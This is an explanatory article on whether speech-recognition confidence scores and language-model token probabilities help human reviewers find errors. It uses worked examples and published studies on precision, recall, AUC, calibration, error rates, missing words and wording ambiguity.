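# Token probabilities and speech-recognition confidence scores as guides to errors for human reviewers

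## What the scores are and how flagging is judged

Speech recognisers turn recorded speech into text, and large language models write text in answer to a prompt. Both build their output from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each one. Designers of transcript editors, chat interfaces and coding tools have used these probabilities to highlight doubtful words, so that a person checking the text can look there first. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) partly answers whether this works for transcription. It examined nine speech recognisers and found that their confidence scores missed about half the errors and that marking doubtful words did not improve people's corrections. The remaining question is whether token probabilities are any more useful to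 people reviewing language-model output.

### Where a token's probability comes from

A language model writes from left to right. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

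p(token) = exp(score of token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

*Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) gives the same formula for the basic confidence measure of a modern speech recogniser, which uses the recording as well as the text it has produced so far.

Suppose the text so far is "The train leaves at" and the vocabulary holds only three words, "nine", "five" and "noon", with raw scores of 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 7.39 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 28.47, gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Software usually reports the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which here are −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and the value falls without limit as the probability nears zero. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a string of tokens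 is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so their logarithms add. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns the log-probability of each output token and up to five of the most likely candidates at that position.

The token that ends up in the text is not always the most likely one. Language models often draw tokens at random from the distribution, and speech recognisers commonly use beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts and picks the one with the best total score. Both methods can choose a token that ranks second at its position, and the probability of such a token cannot exceed one half. More generally, the probability of a token of rank r cannot exceed 1/r, because the r−1 tokens above it are each at least as likely. Jia and Van hamme point out that these lower-ranked tokens look too doubtful even when they are right. In the example, "five"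 would score 0.26 whether or not the train leaves at five.

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign changed. In the example, it is 0.71. For three words, it ranges from 0, when one word has all the probability, to 1.10, when all are equally likely. Entropy describes the position, so it stays at 0.71 whichever word the model produces, while the token probability depends on that word. Even when the model produces the likeliest word, the same token probability can occur with different entropies. If that word has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when the other two have 0.5 and 0, and 1.04 when they have 0.25 each.

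Neither number measures whether an output is correct. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) list both among the standard signals of uncertainty, but caution that a high probability for a particular output may not show that it is correct. Finding out whether low-probability outputs are wrong more often requires counting the errors.

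### From tokens to words

People read words, and many words take several tokens. An interface that marks words has to combine the token scores somehow, and the usual candidates are the mean, the minimum and the product. The rule changes which words get a mark. Here are three invented words under each rule:

| Word | Token probabilities | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
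| Kowalski | 0.30, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| reimbursement | 0.80, 0.84, 0.80, 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

If the interface marks every word scoring below 0.5, it marks only "nine" when it uses the mean, and "nine" and "Kowalski" when it uses the minimum. With the product, it marks all three words, but it includes "reimbursement" only because multiplying four fairly high numbers gives a middling one.

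Unlike the mean and the minimum, the product is a probability of the word, but in many models even the product needs a correction. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) shows that where the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) marks the beginnings of words, as it does for the GPT family, the product leaves out the chance that the word ends there. After "nine", for example, the next token could still turn the word into "nineteen". The paper's correction multiplies the product by the probability that the next token after the word starts a new word, then divides by the same probability taken just before the word.

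The best rule for finding errors is not fully settled. Jia and Van hamme use the mean because it does not give long words lower scores just for being long. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, found this to be a weakness, because long words are wrong more often and a rule that ignores length misses that clue. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, saw the same pattern in one of their recognisers, where 1.1% of words with one or two tokens were wrong, compared with 5.5% of words with more than six.

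Choosing the best of the three rules (product, minimum or mean) often helps only a little, though. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct word. On clean audiobook recordings, Oneață and colleagues measured 0.82 for the product and the minimum, and 0.81 for the mean. Laptev and Ginsburg likewise found that, with plain probabilities, none of the three rules separated correct words from errors well. The choice mattered more when they replaced the probability with a variant of entropy. With one recogniser on harder recordings, the minimum then reached 0.86 and the mean 0.80.

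Scoring a language model's output involves a trade-off between missing errors and flagging correct words. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, note that an average over a whole response can hide a short factual error among many safe words, while the single lowest-scoring token tends to be a rare but correct name or an odd split of a word. Their method averages within each word and then looks for the lowest-scoring pair of neighbouring words. Averaging within a word can also hide an error, as *Kowalski* in the table shows. Once the first token is chosen, the model gives the rest high probabilities, and Shorinwa and colleagues observe that this happens just as readily when the first token is wrong.

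Existing interfaces and detectors combine token scores in different ways. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, built a review interface that averages the log-probabilities of a word's tokens, converts the average back into a probability and subtracts it from 1. "Kowalski" would get an uncertainty of 0.35, and readers can adjust the level above which words are highlighted. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) scores tokens with a separately trained detector and marks a word only if all its tokens score below the threshold, so it would not mark "Kowalski".

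### Judging flags on one sentence

A flag is a mark on a word whose score falls on the doubtful side of a threshold. To see how researchers judge flags, take a speaker who says "Please do not pay the Kowalski invoice before the ninth of May", and a recogniser that returns these eleven words with these scores:

| Word | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.98 | yes |
| do | 0.91 | yes |
| pay | 0.88 | yes |
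| the | 0.99 | yes |
| Kowalski | 0.42 | yes |
| invoices | 0.93 | no |
| before | 0.96 | yes |
| the | 0.99 | yes |
| fifth | 0.35 | no |
| of | 0.99 | yes |
| May | 0.97 | yes |

A threshold of 0.5 flags "Kowalski", which is correct, and "fifth", which is an error. Precision, the share of flags that are on errors, is 50%. Recall, the share of errors that are flagged, is also 50%, because the error "invoices" is not flagged. Any choice of threshold involves a trade-off between precision and recall. Raising it to 0.95 flags both errors but also three correct words, "do", "pay" and "Kowalski", so recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 40%.

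The recogniser's worst error was dropping "not", which reversed the instruction. Neither count includes this error, because a deletion leaves no word to flag. Jia and Van hamme, and Laptev and Ginsburg, leave deletions out of their evaluations for the same reason. Counting it here would cut recall at the lower threshold from a half to a third. The word error rate does include deletions. It is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words spoken, which here is three in twelve, or 25%.

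The AUC needs no threshold. It pairs every error with every correct word and measures the share of pairs in which the error has the lower score. Two errors and nine correct words make 18 pairs. "Fifth" scores lower than all nine correct words and "invoices" scores lower than six, so the AUC is 15/18, or 0.83. This sounds much better than catching half the errors with half the flags on correct words, but both results describe the same eleven scores.

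Calibration is a different property. Scores are calibrated if words scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, words scored 0.6 six times in ten, and so on. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, sorts the words into groups by score and averages the gap between mean score and actual accuracy, weighting each group by its size. In the sentence above, nine words score above 0.5, with a mean of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.89. The other two have a mean of 0.39 and an accuracy of 0.50. The weighted average gap is about 0.08. (Eleven words are far too few for a real estimate.)

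If every word is instead given the sentence's average accuracy, 9/11 or 0.82, as its score, the calibration error falls to zero. But the scores are then useless for flagging, because any threshold flags either every word or none, and the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same argument with a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

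In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) graded more than 10,000 answers from a small language model and compared several confidence scores for them. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.07, better than the 0.11 of the average token log-probability. But the stated confidence took only eight distinct values and ranked answers little better than chance, while the token score reached an AUC of 0.80. Choosing between the two by calibration would therefore have meant choosing the one that ranked answers worse. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. A fixed rescaling that maps, say, every 0.9 to 0.7 can correct calibration afterwards, but it doesn't change the order of the items, and flagging with a threshold depends only on that order.

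Even scores that rank answers fairly well leave reviewers with a lot to check. Yona and colleagues put typical AUCs for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, and simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUC of 0.71. Reducing errors among the accepted answers to 5% meant setting aside 52% of the correct answers, all of which would be false flags for a reviewer.

### When errors are rare

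Precision depends on something that no property of the score can fix, namely how many errors there are to find. Let e be the share of words that are wrong, r the recall, and f the share of correct words that get a flag. Out of N words, e·N are wrong and r·e·N of those carry a flag. The other (1−e)·N are right, and f·(1−e)·N of them carry one too. Dividing the first group of flags by all flags gives

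precision = r·e / (r·e + f·(1−e))

This is Bayes' rule, and N cancels out. Take a detector that catches half the errors (r = 0.5) and flags 4% of the correct words (f = 0.04), and run it over texts of 10,000 words:

| Error rate | Errors flagged | Correct words flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 400 | 368 | 52% |
| 2% | 100 | 392 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 398 | 6% |

As the text improves, the number of flags to review falls much less than the number of errors, because the detector still flags some of the many correct words. A better model therefore makes the same detector's flags less trustworthy. About one flag in two is an error when the error rate is 8%, but only one in seventeen is when the rate is 0.5%. To keep precision at 52% with an error rate of 0.5%, the detector would have to flag about 0.23% of the correct words instead of 4%.

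That conclusion assumes that r and f stay the same when the model improves, and they may not. A better model might give its correct words higher scores, which would lower f, or its remaining errors might be the ones with high scores, which would lower r. Even so, the effect of the error rate is large enough to see in real data. Oneață and colleagues ran one recogniser on four collections of recordings, with word error rates of 2.7%, 6.0%, 13.3% and 28.6%. The AUC fell from 0.82 on the cleanest collection to 0.80 on the third and 0.65 on the last. Precision averaged over all levels of recall rose with the error rate, from 0.22 to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.49, so the flags were most precise on the collection where the scores ranked words worst. The recordings differ in more than their error rates, so this is an illustration rather than a controlled test.

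In a cleaner example from finance, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran one detector of economic announcements over three sets of dates in the same price series. Its precision was 1.00 where every date was a real announcement, 0.91 where 82% were, and 0.18 where about 10% were. The formula predicted 0.177 for the last set, whereas averaging the first two precisions would have given an estimate of 0.955.

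Readers can make the same mistake with tests of text checkers, because researchers tend to fill them with errors. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for false citations. The language model with the best ratio of recall to false flags caught 48% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine entries, rates close to those of the invented detector above. On the benchmark, where more than half the entries are false, those rates give a precision of about 92%. If only 2% of entries were false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, precision would be about 16%.

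Researchers disagree about what this means for the AUC, which does not change with the error rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that the curve behind the AUC, a plot of r against f at every threshold, misleads people when one class is rare. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the curve, arguing that a measure of the detector should not change with the data. It gives an example in which the same point on the curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 when there are nine negatives for every positive and 0.39 when there are 99. Both sides accept that precision depends on the error rate. The AUC is the fairer way to compare two scores on different texts, but precision matters more to a reviewer, and an AUC quoted without an error rate does not show it.

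At 20% precision, a reviewer checks five flags on average to find one error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes, how serious a missed error is and how carefully the reviewer still reads the unflagged words, none of which precision measures. Comparing the scores with a corrected text can show whether they mark the errors, without involving reviewers, but testing whether the flags help people requires an experiment in which some reviewers work with flags and others without.

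## How many errors speech-recognition confidence scores catch

Researchers measure how many errors confidence scores catch by aligning a recogniser's transcript with a correct one, labelling each word right or wrong, and comparing the labels with the scores. The results depend partly on how the scores are computed. Older recognisers scored a word by comparing many complete transcripts with and without it. Most current recognisers, like language models, start from the probability they compute when producing a word, and some add a second network trained to improve on that probability.

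### Lattices and confusion networks

Older recognisers used an acoustic model to estimate how well a recording matched a sequence of words, and a language model to estimate how likely that sequence was as text. The search for the best sentence produced a word lattice, a graph whose links are candidate words with start and end times. Each path through the graph is a possible transcript. Its probability is the product of its acoustic and language-model scores, divided by the sum of those products over all paths. A word's confidence score is its posterior probability, which is the total probability of all the paths that pass through it.

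Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, work through a case in which the speaker said "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's most probable transcript was "I do inside", with a probability of 0.16 and every word wrong. Summing over the ten most probable transcripts gives a different picture:

| Position | Word in the most probable transcript | Word with the highest posterior |
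|---|---|---|
| 1 | I (0.34) | by (0.45) |
| 2 | do (0.29) | doing (0.49) |
| 3 | inside (0.16) | fine (0.28) |

Choosing the best word at each position yields "by doing fine", which has one error instead of three. But these posteriors would mislead a reviewer who used them to flag errors, because the wrong word "by" scores 0.45 and the correct word "fine" only 0.28. Any threshold that flags "by" also flags "fine".

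Lattices are unwieldy, with an average of 1,350 links per spoken word in Mangu and colleagues' main experiment. Their method condenses the lattice into a word confusion network, a row of positions with a short list of competing words at each. It discards links with a posterior below 0.001 and merges links that stand for the same word at overlapping times. It then groups different words that compete for the same stretch of speech, until all the groups form a single sequence. At some positions the words' probabilities add up to less than one, because some paths have no word there. The method assigns the remaining probability to a "delete" entry.

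This entry allows a missing word to have a score. Vertanen (2009), in *Efficient Correction Interfaces for Speech Recognition*, gives a small example:

| Position | Candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 | the 0.8, a 0.2 |
| 2 | cat 0.6, fat 0.3, bat 0.1 |
| 3 | delete 0.6, is 0.4 |
| 4 | sat 1.0 |

The best transcript is "the cat sat", with no word at position 3. But "is" has a probability of 0.4 there, so the recogniser may have dropped a word. Vertanen built an editor that shows such a position as a gap underlined in red, which widens as the confidence falls. An editor can't mark these gaps if it has scores only for the words in the final transcript.

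Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how well posteriors separate right words from wrong ones in telephone conversations in Georgian, Tagalog and Swahili. The AUCs were 0.81 to 0.83, with word error rates between 34% and 39%. The posteriors were too high overall. The usual explanation is that a lattice holds only a fraction of the possible transcripts, so the sum in the denominator is too small. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the uncorrected posteriors did worse than giving every word the average accuracy. Remapping them with a decision tree fixed this but left all three AUCs unchanged, because it kept the words in the same order. A neural network that also took in each word's length, its neighbours and the pauses around it raised the AUCs by about 0.015.

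### The decoder's own probability

End-to-end recognisers replace the separate models with one neural network trained to turn audio into text. In many of them, a decoder writes the transcript token by token and bases each probability on everything written so far, which makes the lattice impractical. In an older system, the paths through "cat" and "bat" could meet again at the same "sat". An end-to-end decoder computes a different probability for "sat" after each of them, so the paths never rejoin and the alternatives multiply with every step. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* that summing over them takes a prohibitive amount of computation. The easy substitute is the softmax probability of the chosen token.

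*Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, computes token probabilities. An encoder converts the recording into numerical features. The decoder combines these features with the tokens written so far, and a final layer produces raw scores, which the softmax turns into probabilities. These are the same quantity as a language model's token probabilities, except that they also depend on the recording.

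The change removed the "delete" entry. At each step the softmax divides the probability among the tokens that could come next. A decoder that skips a word writes the following one, and may give it a high probability. In the Kowalski invoice example, the recogniser left out "not" and still scored the next word, "pay", at 0.88.

Overconfidence is also harder to avoid with end-to-end recognisers. Li and colleagues trained an older type of recogniser and an end-to-end one on the same 100 hours of audiobooks, and both reached a word error rate of 7% to 8%. They kept only the utterances whose confidence exceeded a threshold, and raised the threshold step by step. For the older system, the error rate among the remaining utterances fell steadily. For the end-to-end system, it rose sharply as the threshold neared the top of the scale, because some badly transcribed utterances had the highest scores.

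They suggest several causes. Large, deep networks tend to be poorly calibrated. During training the decoder always receives the correct preceding words, so its probabilities may become unreliable after it makes a mistake. Techniques that improve accuracy can also distort the scores. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to give the right token slightly less than full probability. Removing it made the scores better at separating right tokens from wrong ones, but raised the word error rate from 7.5% to 10.6%.

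### Repairing the probabilities

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a constant T before the softmax:

p(token) = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Developers choose T using transcribed recordings held out of training. A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens without changing which one is most likely. In the earlier train-time example, the raw scores were 3 for "nine", 2 for "five" and 0 for "noon". Setting T to 2 lowers the probability of "nine" from 0.71 to 0.55, and raises "five" from 0.26 to 0.33 and "noon" from 0.04 to 0.12.

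Temperature scaling can slightly change how words rank by confidence, because the result depends on the probabilities of the alternatives at each position. For example, one word might have a probability of 0.52 and two alternatives at 0.24 each, while another has 0.50 and a single alternative at 0.50. At T = 2 the first drops to 0.42 and the second stays at 0.50, so the second now ranks higher. Oneață and colleagues found that a learned temperature worked well in combination with other steps. They scaled the raw scores, replaced the token probability with the negative entropy of the scaled distribution, and summed the results over the tokens in each word.

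Usually, however, scaling improves calibration far more than it helps find errors. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested Whisper on speech in loud noise. They trained a small network to spot tokens whose scores were probably too high and to choose a temperature for each. This cut the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036, but the equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. The equal error rate is the share of errors missed when the threshold is set so that the same share of correct tokens is flagged. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. Jia and Van hamme add that a single constant is a poor fit for recognisers whose scores are too high for some tokens and too low for others.

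A more ambitious fix is to train a separate model to predict whether each word is right. Li and colleagues attached a small network to a trained recogniser, adding only 0.4% to its size. The network's inputs are the decoder's internal state, the part of the audio the decoder is attending to, and the token the decoder chose. To create training data, they masked stretches of the audio to provoke more mistakes, had the recogniser produce eight candidate transcripts of each utterance, and labelled each token as right or wrong by aligning it with the correct text. The resulting scores no longer had the spike of errors given high confidence.

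Later designs differ mainly in size and inputs. Jia and Van hamme use a network with about 400 parameters to score words. Its only inputs are the scores and ranks from beam search, so it can work with recognisers of different designs. On clean audiobook recordings, it reduced the average calibration gap from 1.67% to 0.35%, and the gap in the worst group of words from 17.9% to 8.2%. Aggarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a whole copy of Whisper, replacing the layer that scores the vocabulary with one that outputs a single number. The copy takes the recording and the finished transcript as input, and the number at a word's last token is used as the word's score. In their tests, this worked better than using the minimum, product or mean.

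### Nine systems on the same recordings

Kuhn and colleagues examined the scores that an ordinary customer receives. They ran 90 English recordings of three minutes each through eight commercial services and Whisper, with every system at its most accurate settings. Aligning the 810 transcripts with correct ones gave 394,348 word pairs. For each transcript they then chose the threshold with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and averaged the results for each system:

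| System | Word error rate | Average threshold | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
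| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Precision ranges from 0.41 to 0.55 and recall from 0.36 to 0.64, and both average about a half. The AUCs range from 0.68 to 0.87, much like those of the older recognisers. Recognisers with similar precision can still differ in how much their scores improve on chance. Flagging words at random would give a precision roughly equal to the error rate, which is about 5% for Speechmatics and 24% for Google. The Speechmatics flags were therefore about ten times as precise as random flags, and the Google flags less than twice as precise.

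The scores indicated the accuracy of whole transcripts better than that of single words. A transcript's average confidence correlated with its word error rate at between 0.42 and 0.88 in absolute value, depending on the system, while the correlation between a word's score and its correctness was only 0.27 to 0.54. These are different kinds of coefficient, so the size of the gap is not exact, but a gap is expected because averaging over some 466 words cancels out much of the noise in the individual scores. A low average can therefore show that a transcript is poor even when the word scores are a weak guide to where its errors are.

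The figures in the table are modest, but even they overstate how well the scores work, because Kuhn and colleagues chose each threshold using the correct transcript. An editor has to set the threshold before anyone knows the errors, and on any given transcript a preset threshold can at best match the F1 of the one chosen afterwards. The difference could be large. Whisper's best threshold averaged 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across transcripts, so a setting that suited one recording would often have been far off for another. The nine averages also range from 0.55 to 0.94, so no single setting would suit every system.

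The recall figures also leave out the 7,489 deletions. With an average word error rate of 11%, the nine systems made roughly 43,000 errors in all, so about one in six was a deletion. Counting the deletions as missed errors would lower the average recall from about 52% to about 43%.

To see what the numbers mean for a reviewer, take the Whisper row and a transcript of 1,000 words. At a word error rate of 8% it has about 80 errors. A recall of 0.54 means that 43 of them get a flag. If those 43 make up 48% of all flags, there are about 90 flags, 47 of them on correct words:

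| | Errors | Correct words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 43 | 47 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 37 | 873 | 910 |

A reviewer who checked only the flagged words, and corrected every error among them, would read 9% of the words and remove more than half the errors, bringing them down from 80 to 37. But the unflagged text would still contain an error about every 25 words, so anyone who needs a clean transcript has to read the other 910 words too.

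These counts are approximate, partly because they combine metrics that are averaged over transcripts. For example, a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.54 would give an F1 of 0.51, but Kuhn and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.47 for Whisper. The 80 errors also include deletions, which recall doesn't count. If one in six were a deletion, the flags would catch 36 errors and miss 44.

In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) got a similar result when they used Whisper's token probabilities to flag words in parts of seven Russian lectures, each 20 to 40 minutes long. Flagging about 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors, again not counting missed words. That is about 50 flags per 1,000 words, and because the word error rate was about 9%, at most 33 or so of them would be on errors. They also tried flagging words where Whisper's transcript differed from another recogniser's,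 or from its own transcript of a slowed-down recording. Neither method reliably beat the token probabilities.

Bondarenko and colleagues call this result very practical, while Kuhn and colleagues consider such scores insufficient for automated error detection. Their measurements hardly conflict. Catching a third of the errors by reading a twentieth of the text is useful to someone who will accept an imperfect transcript, but it doesn't help much if the transcript has to be right.

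### Better estimators and harder audio

The table of nine systems shows only how good the exposed scores were on one set of recordings, whose audio Kuhn and colleagues describe as fairly favourable. The best evidence that confidence scores can be better comes from Aggarwal and colleagues, who compared scores from their fine-tuned copy of Whisper with those of an unnamed commercial service. On the harder part of a standard audiobook collection, the service's own scores had an AUC of 0.862, about the same as the best in the table. The copy's scores reached 0.938 on the same transcripts, although it had not been trained on that service's output. Precision at finding errors, averaged over all levels of recall, rose from 0.51 to 0.75. However, this method requires running a second large model on every recording. A version small enough to run with little computing power did worse than the service's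 own scores, with an AUC of 0.821.

Noisy and unfamiliar recordings are a harder test, because a confidence model can learn habits of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Aggarwal and colleagues trained their models on sentences that volunteers had read aloud for the Common Voice project, then tried them on eight other collections. The comparison included a conventional confidence module, a separate network that reads Whisper's internal features. These are the AUCs for five of the nine test sets:

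| Recordings | Word error rate | Whisper's probability | Confidence module | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 10.1% | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| Clean audiobooks | 2.6% | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.922 |
| European Parliament speeches | 7.1% | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.773 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.863 |
| Dinner-party conversations | 25.5% | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.898 |

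The fine-tuned copy beat Whisper's own probability on all nine sets. Its gain was largest on the dinner-party recordings, where people talk casually over background noise, and smallest on the parliamentary speeches. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage to OpenAI's original training of Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied audio. The module had a lower AUC than Whisper's own probability on five of the eight unfamiliar collections, so training a better estimator doesn't guarantee better flags on new material.

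In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found the same dependence on familiar data. Their confidence module, trained on audiobooks, lowered the equal error rate by about a quarter on other clean audiobooks and on TED talks, but by only 8% on telephone conversations. They then trained it further with recordings and text from the talks and telephone calls, using the recogniser's own output in place of human transcripts. The equal error rate fell to 16.1% on the talks and 14.8% on the calls, compared with 24.1% and 20.2% for the plain probability.

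Those are real improvements, but they leave plenty of false flags. The recogniser's word error rate on the talks was 9.4%. If all of its errors were words that could carry a flag, a passage of 1,000 words at the equal-error threshold would look like this:

| Score | Errors flagged, out of 94 | Correct words flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 71 | 218 | 25% |
| Confidence module | 77 | 166 | 32% |
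| Module with data from the new setting | 79 | 146 | 35% |

At this threshold, even the best of the three scores flags almost two correct words for each error it flags, though the ratio would differ at other thresholds.

Background noise makes high scores less reliable. Huo and colleagues mixed speech-like noise into 400 test sentences at 29 levels of loudness. In the mildest noise, Whisper's equal error rate was already about 25%. On a 1,000-word transcript with 80 errors, that rate would mean catching 60 errors and flagging 230 correct words. In the loudest range, where the noise had 3 to 63 times the power of the speech, the rate rose only to 28.8%, but many more errors had high scores. Wrong tokens that scored at least 0.7 made up 11.1% of all the tokens Whisper produced in that range, and no threshold below 0.7 can catch them. Before calculating these figures, Huo and colleagues removed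 the most obvious cases of text that Whisper had invented.

### Missing words

Unfamiliar audio can also turn more of the errors into deletions. Ragni and colleagues took a recogniser trained on Swahili telephone calls and ran it on news and other topical broadcasts:

| | Telephone calls | Broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 24.1% | 23.4% |
| Insertions | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Deletions | 8.3% | 19.0% |
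| Word error rate | 35.5% | 43.7% |

Errors were more common in the broadcasts than in the telephone calls, but only because the recogniser left out more words. Wrong words that a reviewer could see were slightly rarer. If flags caught half of the visible errors in both cases, they would catch 38% of all errors in the telephone calls but only 28% in the broadcasts. When Ragni and colleagues selected telephone speech by its average confidence, errors of all kinds became rarer up to an average of about 0.8, but above that, omissions began to increase again.

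A model can learn to predict where words are missing, even without a lattice. The neural network that Ragni and colleagues trained to improve the word scores also estimated, for each word, whether the recogniser had dropped the word after it. Its AUC for this task was 0.73 to 0.74, about 0.1 lower than for visible errors. They attributed the lower AUC to the small number of deletions in the training data and the limited information the network received.

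Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence*, trained a confidence model for a Google recogniser to score each word, judge whether the whole utterance was right, and estimate how many words were missing from each gap. The combined training had little effect on the word scores overall. The AUC rose from 0.927 to 0.929 on voice searches and from 0.875 to 0.882 on map queries full of rare place names. In one map query, the recogniser dropped the street name "upsal" and turned the next word, "at", into "absolut". The model trained on word scores alone gave "absolut" 0.62, and the combined model gave it 0.24. At a threshold of 0.5, only the combined model would have flagged the word, and a reviewer who checked it against the recording would probably have heard the missing name as well.

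## Why a token probability means something else in open-ended text

A recording determines what its transcript should say. If the speaker said "ninth", every other word in that place is wrong, so a low confidence score for the word suggests that the transcript may be wrong there. But an answer, a summary or a program can be correctly worded in many ways, and a language model divides its probability among the acceptable synonyms, word orders and variable names. A low token probability may therefore mean only that the same thing could have been put another way.

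### How wording splits the probability

Suppose, in an invented example, that someone asks a model when an invoice is due, and the model could give four answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 9 May | 0.30 |
| May 9 | 0.25 |
| the ninth of May | 0.20 |
| 5 May | 0.25 |

The ninth has a total probability of 0.75, but its most likely wording has a probability of only 0.30, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. The probability of the meaning would be more useful to a reviewer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express the meaning. Nobody can list all those texts. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning and use the largest group's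 share as the confidence.

Entropy runs into the same difficulty, because the entropy over possible answers has two parts:

entropy of wordings = entropy of meanings + average entropy of the wordings within each meaning

In a transcript, uncertainty about wording adds almost nothing to the entropy, but in open-ended text it can add more than uncertainty about the answer does. If a model puts all its probability on one date but has four equally likely ways to write it, the entropy is 1.39. If it splits its probability equally between two dates, with one way to write each, the entropy is only 0.69, even though the date itself is in doubt.

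*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small Qwen model. On an opinion question, the model's token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of the same position. On a maths question, its sampled answers agreed but were wrong.

Length also distorts the score, because multiplying token probabilities lowers the score of a long sentence even more than that of a long word. Averaging over the tokens removes most of the effect of length, but not the effect of wording. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, give both length and wording as reasons why the probability of a text is not the same as the reliability of the answer it contains.

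Splitting probability among different beginnings of the correct answer can even change which answer the model gives. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) describe a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C", the start of another accepted name, 0.131. Together these correct beginnings had about half the probability. But "Mos", which begins a different answer, had 0.312, so a model that always picks the most likely token writes "Mos".

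### False flags and missed errors

The most common false flags fall on choices of wording. For example, a model summarizing a council meeting might write that members "postponed" a vote and give that word a probability of 0.35 because "delayed" and "deferred" were nearly as likely. A reviewer who checks the flag finds no error. The same thing happens in code when a variable could be called either "total" or "result". These flags lower precision, especially when errors are rare.

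Conversely, a false statement can have a high probability. Suppose a lease sets the notice period at 45 days and a model's summary gives it as 30. Thirty days is more typical, so "30" might have a probability of 0.95. A myth that is common in the training text can score just as high.

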